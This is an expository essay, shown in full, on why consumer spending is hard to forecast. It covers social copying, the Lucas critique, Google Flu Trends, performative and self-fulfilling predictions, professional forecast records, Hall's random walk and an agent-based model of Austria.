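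Suppose that, by luck, A's share starts above *π*. On average, the next visitor's choice closes only a fraction *β*/(*n* + 1) of the gap, where *n* is the number of earlier visitors. Compounded over many visitors, these reductions shrink the expected gap roughly in proportion to *n*^(−*β*). If visitors rely entirely on their own taste (*β* = 1), doubling the number of visitors roughly halves the expected gap. If *β* is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many visitors. Differences still cancel out eventually, but a market might close long before then.

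Copying can also make prediction easier once the process has begun. In the ten markets in the data with the strongest social influence, Colbaugh and colleagues waited until the average download share was at least 1.1 times the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead, and then picked the leader. This rule identified the eventual winner in 90% of the markets, within about the first 5% of their activity. Among successful songs, appeal to independent listeners explained less than half of the variation in final share, while data from the first 15% of a market's activity explained about 80%. Because these predictions need early data from the market, they could help a record company decide which song to promote but not which song to record.

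The experiment is weaker evidence about totals than about winners. In the two-song model every visitor downloads one song, so total downloads equal the number of visitors, whatever they copy. Similarly, a fashion for one brand of trainers may leave total spending on shoes unchanged. Copying can make a forecast of total spending less accurate when people copy how much to spend. If households cut back because their neighbours do, the cuts could spread from town to town.

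### Predicting hits on Twitter

Music Lab had a few thousand visitors in each condition. Martin and colleagues studied the limits of prediction in a much larger dataset of 852 million tweets with links, which 51 million people posted in February 2015. They tried to predict how many times users would repost each tweet, using only information available before it was posted. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and tested them on the last week.

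The content of a tweet gave an R² below 0.05, even when the researchers added the past success of the same link. Basic facts about the person who posted it, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding that person's past success raised it to 0.42 for all tweets. The best R², 0.48, came from the 183 million tweets for which the researchers had every kind of information. The person's past success alone did almost as well as all the information combined, so the researchers suspected that much of the remaining error was due to chance.

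To test this idea, the researchers built an artificial network of 7 million users. They set each post's reproduction number, which is the average number of people each person passed it on to. They started posts from 10,000 different users with 800 different reproduction numbers and ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 8 billion runs. Runs with the same user and reproduction number could differ only by chance, so the researchers could calculate the R² of a forecaster who knew both exactly in advance.

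When all posts were equally good and the reproduction number matched real tweets, that R² was 0.93. It fell to 0.60 when the quality of posts varied by 15%, even though the forecaster still knew each post's quality exactly. This is probably because a wider range of quality includes more posts with high reproduction numbers, which spread furthest and vary most in final size from run to run.

A forecaster with imperfect knowledge does even worse. In a set of posts with a reproduction number of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in estimating that number rose from 20% to 30%. The researchers concluded that the real limit on prediction is probably close to the accuracy they had achieved with actual tweets.

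That conclusion depends on a simplified model in which the artificial network never changed and all users were equally likely to pass on a given post. R² is also very sensitive to a few hugely popular posts. Even so, the simulation shows that perfect knowledge of the starting conditions may not give a perfect forecast when chance decides each step. A spending forecaster who knew every household's income and tastes could still be wrong about which new product would sell.

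### How much of the error is chance?

Researchers who study the course of people's lives disagree on the same question. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data collected from children's birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and persistence, the family's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, a parent had lost a job or a parent had taken job training. Salganik and the other organisers reported in 2020 that the best R² was only about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four.

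Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed 40 of the families in the study at length for a paper published in 2024. They used the families' accounts to look for the sources of the prediction errors, and combined this evidence with a standard mathematical breakdown of prediction error. They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

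Yan and Rahal admire the interviews but argue that the result, like all such claims, holds only for what researchers can measure now. The challenge used ordinary survey data, while newer studies use official records and essays that people wrote as children, and some have begun to make accurate predictions. They worry that calling lives unpredictable could discourage governments from using better predictions to help people early.

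Part of this disagreement is about words, because one side is describing prediction with the data researchers are likely to have, and the other is describing the limit that perfect data would set. Yan and Rahal suggest adding and removing kinds of information from the same prediction task to see how quickly each reduces the error. They acknowledge that their breakdown of error assumes the relationships being studied stay the same, and that the amount of chance may change if society does.

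The outcome of this dispute may matter little for forecasting a national total. Suppose better data halved the part of each household's forecast error that is unique to that household, from 100% of average spending to 50%, but did nothing to reduce the 1% error that all households share. The forecast of total spending would still be off by 1%. Most facts about particular households, which Hayek thought no observer could ever collect, would hardly improve the forecast unless they also revealed something affecting many households at once.

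It is very hard to predict, for example, whether one parent will lose a job, though better data on that parent's skills and employer might help. The number of parents who lose their jobs in a year, however, depends largely on whether there is a recession. Detailed records could still reveal a shared change early. If millions of bank customers began to cut back in the same week, their card payments would show it well before the official spending figures came out. That would improve a nowcast, but it might give little warning of a recession a year away.

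## Do people's rules of behaviour stay fixed?

People can change how they behave in response to taxes, inventions and published forecasts, whereas a gas molecule rebounds from a wall in the same way regardless of taxes, inventions or what physicists publish about gases. Households may spend differently when taxes change, when a new way of shopping appears, or when they read that a recession is coming. A model fitted to their past behaviour then describes habits they have given up. This error does not average out in a large population, because one change can affect millions of households at once.

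### The Lucas critique

In the 1970s economists often predicted the effects of a new policy by putting it into equations for spending, investment and wages that they had estimated from past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this method could not work. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. A new policy changes what they should expect, so it also changes the equations.

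His simplest example is consumer spending. It relies on permanent income, which is the steady yearly amount that would be worth as much as all the income a household expects to receive:

spending = *k* × permanent income + random variation

actual income = permanent income + temporary income

An economist with historical records sees spending and actual income, but not permanent income. The slope that best fits the records is

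slope = *k* × Var(permanent) ÷ [Var(permanent) + Var(temporary)]

where Var is the variance. Suppose households spend 90% of permanent income (*k* = 0.9) and two-thirds of the past variation in income was permanent. The fitted slope is then 0.6, so the economist forecasts that a tax cut of $1,000 per household will raise yearly spending by $600.

In this model, a permanent tax cut of $1,000 a year raises households' permanent income by $1,000, so they spend $900 more a year. If they discount the future at about 5% a year, a one-year cut of $1,000 is worth about $50 a year for ever, so they spend only $45 more a year.

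| Tax cut of $1,000 per household | Forecast from fitted slope | Households' response | Response of 130 million households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | $600 | $900 | $117 billion |
| One year only | $600 | $45 | $6 billion |

The fitted slope gives a forecast of $78 billion whether the tax cut is temporary or permanent. The errors are at most 0.4% of total American spending, so they might go unnoticed in a forecast of the total. But for a government that wants to know the tax cut's effect, the forecast is 13 times too large if the cut is temporary and a third too small if it is permanent.

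More data of the same kind would only make the estimated slope of 0.6 more precise. The slope would change if governments began sending out frequent one-off rebates. If temporary changes came to make up half the variation in income, the slope would fall to 0.45, even though households' tastes had not changed.

The error can be even larger for business investment. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists usually estimated the effect of such credits as if firms expected them to be permanent, but a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. In his calculation, a credit that firms know is short-lived could raise the stock of equipment they want about seven times as much as a permanent one would. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, the ratio was about 4.5.

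Lucas praised forecasters' short-term record and said it was good because they constantly adjusted their models. They ignored data from before 1947, re-estimated equations often, and shifted a forecast up or down if the model had recently erred in one direction. These adjustments work while behaviour changes slowly. He concluded that his argument matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts. It does matter for a temporary tax surcharge, which lowers people's after-tax income but hardly affects their spending, so the share of income they spend jumps at once.

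The critique therefore matters little for a forecast of next year's consumer spending if policy stays much the same. It matters most when a government makes an unusual policy change, which is also when officials most want a forecast.

### Are the preferences underneath more stable?

Lucas proposed estimating the factors that produce the fitted equations, such as households' tastes and how much they discount the future, and then working out how people with those tastes would respond to a new policy. In the example, an economist who knew *k* and the discount rate could forecast both the $900 and the $45. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes one way to do this with existing models, by letting people's expectations adjust to the simulated policy, and applies it to two models of the American economy.

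The remedy requires people to understand the policy. If officials make a series of unannounced decisions, households learn the pattern slowly and unevenly, and Lucas thought economists could not predict their response. He concluded that governments must tell citizens what their policies are if they want to forecast how citizens will react.

According to Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's strategy is open to his own objection. If governments choose policies for reasons, people with rational expectations will already have allowed for the chance that the policy would change, so an economist can't treat the change as a complete surprise. Grossman's solution was to model governments' choices as well, which gives the forecaster one more kind of behaviour to predict.

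Evidence that the underlying preferences are stable is mixed. David Johnson, Jonathan Parker and Nicholas Souleles reported in 2006 that American households spent 20–40% of their 2001 tax rebates on nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, within about three months. That is several times what the simple permanent-income model implies for a one-off payment. Households that are short of cash may spend a windfall immediately, even if they know it will not recur. This does not make the fitted slope reliable, but it shows that a model can allow for expectations and still get the response wrong.

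Models of whole economies have had similar trouble. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models built on forward-looking behaviour may be less stable than the older models they were meant to replace. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez reported in 2007 that parameters assumed to be fixed drifted over time, and that those describing how firms set prices moved with inflation. People's tastes may also change with experience. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found in 2011 that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks.

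Studying the behaviour behind the fitted equations can still show whether an estimate will be too high or too low. But economists have found nothing in human behaviour as constant as the magnetic strength of an electron.

### When the relationships break

A structural break is a change in the relationships a model was fitted to, after which its forecasts go wrong. Google Flu Trends is a well-documented case. Google built it to estimate current flu levels in the United States from searches, because the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arrive about two weeks late. In February 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than twice the CDC's.

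In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues examined the failure. They found that the system's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They also compared its mean absolute error with that of a simple baseline that used old CDC figures and the time of year.

| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Skill against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
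| Old CDC figures and time of year (baseline) | 0.311 | 0% |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | −56% |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 25% |

Part of the problem was there from the start, because Google had chosen the best matches to only 1,152 data points from 50 million search terms, so some would match by coincidence. Its engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, which people search for in winter, when flu is common. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season.

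Lazer and colleagues thought that changes to the search engine were a likely cause of the later errors. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to return possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could lead healthy people to search for flu more often. Alarming news coverage, which the press blamed, seems a weaker explanation, because the system made no such errors during earlier flu scares and one bad season cannot explain two years of high estimates. The researchers could not settle the question because Google never published its list of search terms.

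Combining the two sources gave a better result, so the searches still contained useful information. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, Lazer and colleagues stressed that not all big-data projects have these problems. Flu Trends might have stayed accurate if its engineers had regularly checked its estimates against the CDC's figures and corrected them. Weather models based on machine learning also need retraining, but the physical laws governing the air stay fixed, whereas the way people search can change when a company redesigns its website.

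US consumer spending broke from its usual pattern in the spring of 2020. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first estimates, Americans' after-tax income rose by 12.9% between March and April, mainly because of emergency government payments, but their spending fell by 13.6%. A model in which households spend a steady share of their income would have forecast a 12.9% rise in spending, an error of more than 26 percentage points. Households saved 33% of their after-tax income that April, compared with about 8% in February. By mid-2022 they were saving a smaller share than before the pandemic, so a model refitted to the lockdown months would have forecast too little spending.

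It is debatable whether people's rules of behaviour changed during the lockdown, since many restaurants and shops had closed and people who wanted to eat out could not. A model that represented the closures might have done much better, as the one from Farmer's group did for Britain's output. But nobody had fitted a spending model to data from a lockdown, and few would have thought to include a lockdown in one.

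### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change behaviour. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a story about an imaginary bank, set in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Its customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once.

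A forecast can also become wrong because people respond to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service whose prediction of light traffic on a road attracts drivers until the road is busy. Reflexivity is the general name for the effect of a forecast or theory on the behaviour it describes.

A physical system can be built so that predicting its behaviour changes that behaviour. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) discusses the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's example of a fire-control system for guns, which predicts where a shot will land and corrects the aim if it would miss. Although the system obeys only natural laws, engineers had to design this feedback into it, while publishing a forecast about people can create such feedback by accident.

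In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani responded in 1954 in *The Predictability of Social Events*, as did Herbert Simon in a paper on election polls. They accepted that a public forecast can change the outcome, but proved that a correct one can still exist.

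*R*(*x*) is the outcome when the published forecast is *x*, and both are assumed to lie between 0 and 1. The proof requires *R* to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause small changes in the outcome.

1. If the forecast is 0, the outcome is at least 0, so *R*(*x*) − *x* is zero or positive.
2. If the forecast is 1, the outcome is at most 1, so *R*(*x*) − *x* is zero or negative.
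3. A continuous quantity cannot pass from positive to negative without being zero somewhere in between.
4. At that point *R*(*x*) = *x*, so the forecast comes true after everyone has read it.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that spending growth next year, in per cent, will be

outcome = 1.4 + 0.3 × forecast

because an optimistic forecast encourages people to spend. A forecaster who ignores this effect publishes 1.4, and growth turns out to be 1.4 + 0.42 = 1.82. A forecaster who allows for it solves *x* = 1.4 + 0.3*x*, which gives *x* = 1.4 ÷ 0.7 = 2.0. If that forecaster publishes 2.0, growth is 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0, and the forecast is exactly right.

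Solving the equation requires knowing how people will respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters would have to know every relationship in the economy, including how far the public will believe the forecast. Suppose people give the forecast only half the weight the forecaster expected, so the 0.3 becomes 0.15. The correct forecast is then about 1.65, and publishing 2.0 leads to growth of 1.7.

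Grunberg and Modigliani thought the remaining difficulties were mostly those of making a private forecast, which nobody outside sees. Palacio-Vera's model suggests this depends on how people respond to one another. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, while "trackers" do the same, like customers in a bank run. If many people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one is not, because people make the forecast true by acting on it. The main obstacle is then getting people to believe the forecaster.

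A response can have several fixed points. For Merton's bank, either "the bank will survive" or "the bank will fail" could come true once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) warns that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy has a reason to pick the fixed point that earns the best score, whatever its effects on people. The paper also finds that a prediction market, in which people trade on what will happen, settles close to a fixed point if each trader is small.

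### When no single forecast can come true

The 1954 proof does not hold if people's response to a forecast can change abruptly. For example, 1,000 drivers might all use a road when a traffic service forecasts 500 cars or fewer on it, and all avoid it when the forecast is higher. Any forecast the service published would then be wrong, because 1,000 cars would turn up after a forecast of 500 or fewer and none after a higher one.

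According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics, including the sociologist Richard Henshel, think such jumps are so common in social life that the 1954 result, which assumes continuous responses, rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different limit. In his model of a whole economy under uncertainty, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

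A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by choosing at random which forecast to publish. If the traffic service announces 500 cars on half of all days and 501 on the rest, its average forecast is 500.5 and the average number of cars is 500. Perdomo (2025) proves more generally, in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, that as long as outcomes stay within known bounds, a forecaster can always find a randomised rule whose forecasts match the outcomes on average, however people respond. The rule can also pass many more detailed checks, such as checks on particular groups of people, and finding it takes a reasonable amount of data and computing.

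Such forecasts can be useless. The traffic service would be right on average and wrong by about 500 cars every day. Perdomo's example is an event whose probability is always slightly closer to a half than the forecast:

- If the forecast is 50% or less, the event's probability is 1 percentage point higher than the forecast.
- If the forecast is more than 50%, the probability is 1 point lower.

No single forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and just over 50% is right on average, but the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, and their expected squared error of about 0.25 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always publishes 0% does far better, because the event then happens only 1% of the time, giving an expected squared error of 0.01. This forecaster succeeds by steering people towards a predictable outcome,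 whereas a weather forecaster cannot influence the weather.

National consumer spending is less likely to jump than traffic on one road. Each household may have a threshold, such as the forecast unemployment rate at which it would postpone buying a car. But if the thresholds differ, millions of small jumps add up to an almost smooth response, and the 1954 proof applies approximately. Large jumps are more likely when households have the same threshold, or when one institution acts for all of them, as when a government suspends a tax once a forecast passes a fixed level.

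### Refitting a model that changes its own data

Most forecasters do not know how people will respond to a forecast, so they publish it, see what happens and refit their models. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this process, which they called performative prediction. It covers models that make many predictions about individuals, such as credit or medical risk scores, as well as single forecasts of a total. People respond to a model's predictions, so the next round of data differs from the data used to fit it. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data collected while it is in use gives the same model.

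The spending example shows when refitting leads to a stable forecast. Suppose a forecaster first publishes 1.4 and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast, while everything else stays the same. The correct forecast is 2.0 for both responses below.

| Forecast | If outcome = 1.4 + 0.3 × forecast | If outcome = 5 − 1.5 × forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Second | 1.82 | 2.90 |
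| Third | 1.95 | 0.65 |
| Fourth | 1.98 | 4.03 |

With the weaker response, each refit shrinks the gap between the forecast and 2.0 to 0.3 times its previous size. With the stronger response, which is also self-defeating, each refit makes the gap 1.5 times as large. A correct forecast exists in this case too, but refitting moves the forecast away from it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar rule for models with many parameters. Let *ε* be how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, *β* how strongly the data affect the direction in which the model should be corrected, and *γ* how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from the best fit. The ratio is

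*ρ* = *εβ* ÷ *γ*

If *ρ* is below 1, each refit reduces the distance from the stable model to at most *ρ* times its previous value. In the weaker spending example, *ρ* is 0.3. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that refitting may not settle if any of the three conditions behind the rule is missing, and that even successful refitting only approaches the stable model. In practice, users stop when the changes become small.

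People who ignore the forecast make refitting more stable. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share *α* of the data does not react, the ratio falls from *ρ* to (1 − *α*) × *ρ*. If 40% of spending came from households that ignored the forecast, the ratio of 1.5 in the table would fall to 0.9, and refitting would slowly settle.

Finding a stable model suddenly becomes harder when the ratio exceeds 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that it is then as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game between several players, for which nobody has a fast general method. This holds even when the ratio is just above 1 and the responses are very simple. School algebra solves the spending example because it has only one unknown, but a model with thousands of parameters may have no such shortcut.

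Many real uses violate the conditions because officials act on thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this often makes people's outcomes change abruptly at the threshold. If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 20%, a patient predicted at 21% may fare much better than one at 19%. The model will then appear to have overestimated the risk of the patients whom treatment helped.

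Randomising helps here too. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that some random mixture of models is always stable, however people respond. For a model with *d* parameters and a tolerated error of *e*, a forecaster can find such a mixture after roughly *d* × log(1/*e*) releases. Earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/*e*. With 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, the new method needs on the order of 100 releases. A social media company that updates its model a few dozen times a year could finish within several years, but economists who publish quarterly would need about 25 years, during which the economy would change for other reasons.

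A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them. For example, a lender that refuses everyone in one district never finds out that some of them would have repaid.

### How strongly do people respond to forecasts?

These results matter more for consumer spending if people respond strongly to forecasts. Randomised trials offer the best evidence of how strongly they do, because researchers can compare people who saw a forecast with similar people who did not.

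Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber ran a trial with nearly 20,000 Americans and reported the results in 2022. People who learned only the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their inflation expectations about as much as people who read its full policy statement. A news article about the Federal Reserve's meeting had about half the effect. Many households therefore respond to official information when somebody shows it to them.

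Coibion and other colleagues followed Dutch households for longer to see whether changed expectations affected spending. Those who came to expect higher inflation sharply cut spending on durable goods such as cars and appliances, apparently because they also became more pessimistic about their real incomes. The effect on other spending was too uncertain to measure. In a later trial in the euro area, some households were told about professional forecasts of economic growth, including how much the forecasters disagreed. Households that became more uncertain about the economy spent less in the following months. A forecast can therefore affect spending through its stated range as well as its central number.

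Election forecasts can move votes in either direction. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* distinguishes the bandwagon effect, in which a party that is gaining in the polls attracts more voters, from the underdog effect, in which a losing party wins sympathy. In a survey experiment with Americans, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind, especially if they often talked about their vote with others. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* notes that polls on policy issues can also create bandwagons. According to *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, researchers still dispute which effect is more common, and the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters see polls or results from districts that voted earlier.

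Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes tested how people respond to the election odds that some news sites publish. They reported in 2020 that these odds made people more certain who would win, confused many of them and reduced turnout. A candidate polling at 55% may have a very high chance of winning, and some supporters who see those odds may decide that they need not vote.

These trials probably overstate the effect of an ordinary forecast, because the researchers made sure that people read the forecasts. Suppose readers respond as in the spending example, with growth rising by 0.3 points for each point in the forecast, but account for only a tenth of national spending. National growth would then rise by only 0.03 points for each point in the forecast. A forecaster who ignored this response and published 1.4% would see growth of 1.44%, an error too small to notice among the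 forecast's other errors.

Forecasts also reach a few readers with much more influence. If a forecast of recession leads a central bank to cut interest rates, spending may hold up and the forecast may look mistaken. A forecaster can avoid some of this feedback by publishing a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) examines the case in which a forecast affects which action people take but not what follows from each action. In that case, a forecast such as "if interest rates fall by one point, spending will grow by 2%" stays valid after publication. But the forecaster must know how a cut in interest rates affects spending to make such a forecast, and a relationship fitted to past data may be a poor guide to that, as Lucas warned.

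## How accurately has consumer spending been forecast?

In calm years, professional forecasts of consumer spending are fairly accurate, but so are simple guesses. According to the first official estimates, American consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, grew by 2.7% in 2016 and 2017 and by 2.6% in 2018 and 2019. Repeating the previous year's figure would therefore have predicted growth to within 0.1 percentage points in each year from 2017 to 2019. Spending then fell by 3.9% in 2020 and rose by 7.9% in 2021, and no simple rule or forecast made before the pandemic came close.

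### The professional record

Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of American GDP, and forecasts of GDP have a longer and better documented record than forecasts of spending. Each October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts GDP growth for the following year. The table compares its forecasts for the United States with the first official estimates, and with a baseline of 2% growth every year, which is close to the long-run rate Federal Reserve policymakers assumed in 2015.

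| Year | Spending growth | GDP growth | IMF forecast of GDP growth | IMF's miss (points) | Miss of "always 2%" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 2017 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2018 | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2019 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2020 | −3.9% | −3.5% | 2.1% | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% | 2.6 | 3.7 |
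| 2022 | 2.8% | 2.1% | 5.2% | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 2023 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.3 | 0.8 |

From 2016 to 2019, the IMF and a baseline that always predicts 2% growth both missed by about 0.5 percentage points on average. From 2020 to 2023, the IMF missed by 3.2 points and the baseline by about 2.5. Over all nine years, the IMF's skill was about −30% against this baseline. Its skill was about +26% against a rule that predicts the same growth as last year, because that rule failed badly when the economy slumped and rebounded. Nine years that include a pandemic are too few to show which comparison is more typical.

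Tom Stark, an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, found in 2010 that the forecasters in the bank's survey beat a simple statistical baseline for the current quarter and the next, but that their advantage faded quickly after that. Their typical error for GDP growth one quarter ahead has been around 2 percentage points at an annual rate, or half a per cent of a quarter's output.

The pandemic shows how much a forecast's accuracy depends on how far ahead it looks. In February 2020 the panel expected growth of about 2% for the second quarter. In May, with the lockdowns under way, it forecast a fall of about 32% at an annual rate, close to the first official estimate of 32.9%. But it underestimated the recovery, forecasting growth of about 11% for the third quarter, when the first estimate was 33.1%.

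Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In November 2022 the panel expected GDP to grow by only 0.7% in 2023 and put the risk of a fall in the first quarter at 47%. GDP grew by 2.5% that year, largely because households kept spending. The panel's forecast was off by 1.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the 2% rule. The panel has also raised its forecast for 2026 growth by 0.7 points in a single quarter, which is more than the IMF's average miss in the calm years before the pandemic.

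Since 2007 the Federal Reserve has published error ranges beside its policymakers' economic projections, based on several forecasters' errors over the previous twenty years. The range for the following year's GDP growth is a little under 2 percentage points either way, and the outcome should fall inside it about 70% of the time. If the projection is 2%, a usual growth rate, the range runs from near zero to almost 4%.

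Forecasts with errors of this size can have little skill. Peter Tulip, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2009 that American output had become much steadier since the 1980s, but hardly easier to predict beyond the next few months. If growth varies less but the errors stay the same size, R² falls towards zero, even though the forecasts are no less accurate.

Forecasters have done better against simple rules in some other countries. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) lists the autumn forecasts that seven institutions made for Austrian GDP growth in the following year. From 2011 to 2019, the average of the seven missed by 0.54 percentage points. Repeating the previous year's growth would have missed by 0.87 points and forecasting 2% every year by 0.84, so the institutions' error was 35% to 40% smaller. Nearly all of their advantage over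 the 2% rule came from 2012 to 2015, when the euro area debt crisis held growth down and forecasters could already see it happening. Jaraiz also cites average one-year errors of about 1.3 points for the IMF's forecasts of advanced economies and 1.5 points for those of the OECD.

### Hall's random walk

In 1978 the economist Robert Hall gave a reason why changes in spending should be hard to foresee, even for a forecaster with excellent data. He started from the idea of permanent income, on which Robert Lucas also relied, and assumed that households plan ahead sensibly:

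1. Households prefer a steady standard of living, so they spread the income they expect over the years.
2. Their spending today therefore already reflects everything they know about their future income.
3. They change their plans only when they learn something new.
4. Nobody can predict news in advance, so nobody can predict the change in spending that it causes.

With some simplifying assumptions about tastes and interest rates, the result is

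next quarter's spending = this quarter's spending + usual growth + effect of news

In Hall's model, consumer spending follows a random walk, so past income, past spending and any other public information should not help predict its next change. For example, if an employer announces in January that wages will rise in July, households spend more from January, and their spending does not jump in July. The best forecast is the usual growth rate, and no forecaster can consistently beat it.

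Hall tested this on American data from after the Second World War. As the theory implied, past income did not help predict changes in spending. Past share prices did help a little.

Later economists found larger departures. Marjorie Flavin reported in 1981 that spending responds to changes in income that households could have foreseen. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw estimated in 1989 that about half of all income goes to households that spend what they currently receive. If so, a forecaster who expects income to grow by one percentage point more than usual should add about half a point to the forecast for spending growth. The large response to the 2001 tax rebates is consistent with this estimate. However, this method requires a good forecast of income, and income depends on whether there will be a recession.

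Surveys of consumers' mood improve forecasts slightly. Christopher Carroll, Jeffrey Fuhrer and David Wilcox found in 1994 that past readings of the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment explained about 14% of the variation in spending growth, and much less once they accounted for other known facts. Explaining 14% of the variation reduces the typical error by only about 7% (√(1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.93), for example from 0.5 points to about 0.46.

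Some predictability can also arise from the way statisticians measure spending, because official figures are totals over a quarter. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that when a random walk is averaged over successive periods, each change in the average has a correlation of about 0.25 with the next, even though changes in the walk itself are unpredictable. Forecasters can use this correlation, but it has nothing to do with households' plans and gives an R² of only about 0.06.

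Hall's result therefore holds as an approximation, but it does not predict how large the news will be. The usual growth rate was a good forecast for 2017, when there was little news, but not for 2020, when a great deal of news reached every household at once.

### Equilibrium models

Central banks often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which build Hall's forward-looking households into a model of the whole economy. In a standard version, households choose how much to spend, save and work to be as well off as possible over time, firms set prices to maximise profit, and a central bank sets interest rates by a rule. "Equilibrium" means that everyone's plans fit together, so households buy what firms sell. Random shocks, for example to productivity or government spending, disturb the economy, and economists estimate the size of these shocks and the strength of habits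 from past data. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the best-known version in 2007. Most such models represent all households with one typical household and assume that people know how the economy works.

Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested a model of this kind in 2010, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. From the early 1990s to the mid-2000s, the model forecast American growth and inflation about as well as the Federal Reserve's staff and a statistical model did, but all of them did poorly. A forecast of constant growth was hard to beat. Edge and Gürkaynak pointed out that there was little to predict in such a calm period, so poor forecasts did not prove that the model described the economy badly.

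*Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model* (Hommes and Poledna, 2023) reports that the Smets and Wouters model did not predict the 2008 crisis and had difficulty explaining the depth and length of the recession. Economists have since added banks and credit limits to such models, which improves forecasts in periods of financial distress but can make them worse in calm ones.

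### How to simulate every person in Austria

Farmer's proposal to simulate an economy from the bottom up was not tested as a forecasting method until a few years ago. Older agent-based models of whole economies reproduced general patterns, such as booms and slumps, in an imaginary country. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024) explain in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* that modellers usually set the starting state of the people and firms at random. To forecast, a model must start from the state of a real country in a particular month and produce output that anyone can compare with published figures.

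*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of Austria with one simulated person for each real one.

The model starts in the last quarter of 2010 with 4,729,215 economically active people and 4,130,385 others, such as children and pensioners. The number of firms in each of 62 industries comes from business records. Data on how much steel, electricity or legal advice each industry buys from the others to produce a unit of output come from national accounts. The researchers scaled the starting state so that total GDP, its main components and the size of each industry exactly match the official figures for that quarter.

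**Give them rules.** Every household spends a fixed share of the income it expects, about 94% in the 2010 version. Firms decide how much to make and what to charge from their recent sales, expected growth and expected inflation. Households and firms estimate growth and inflation with the same simple rule, which economists call AR(1):

next value = *a* + *b* × current value

They re-estimate *a* and *b* each quarter from the model's own history. The central bank sets its interest rate by a fixed formula, and the single bank refuses loans to firms with too much debt.

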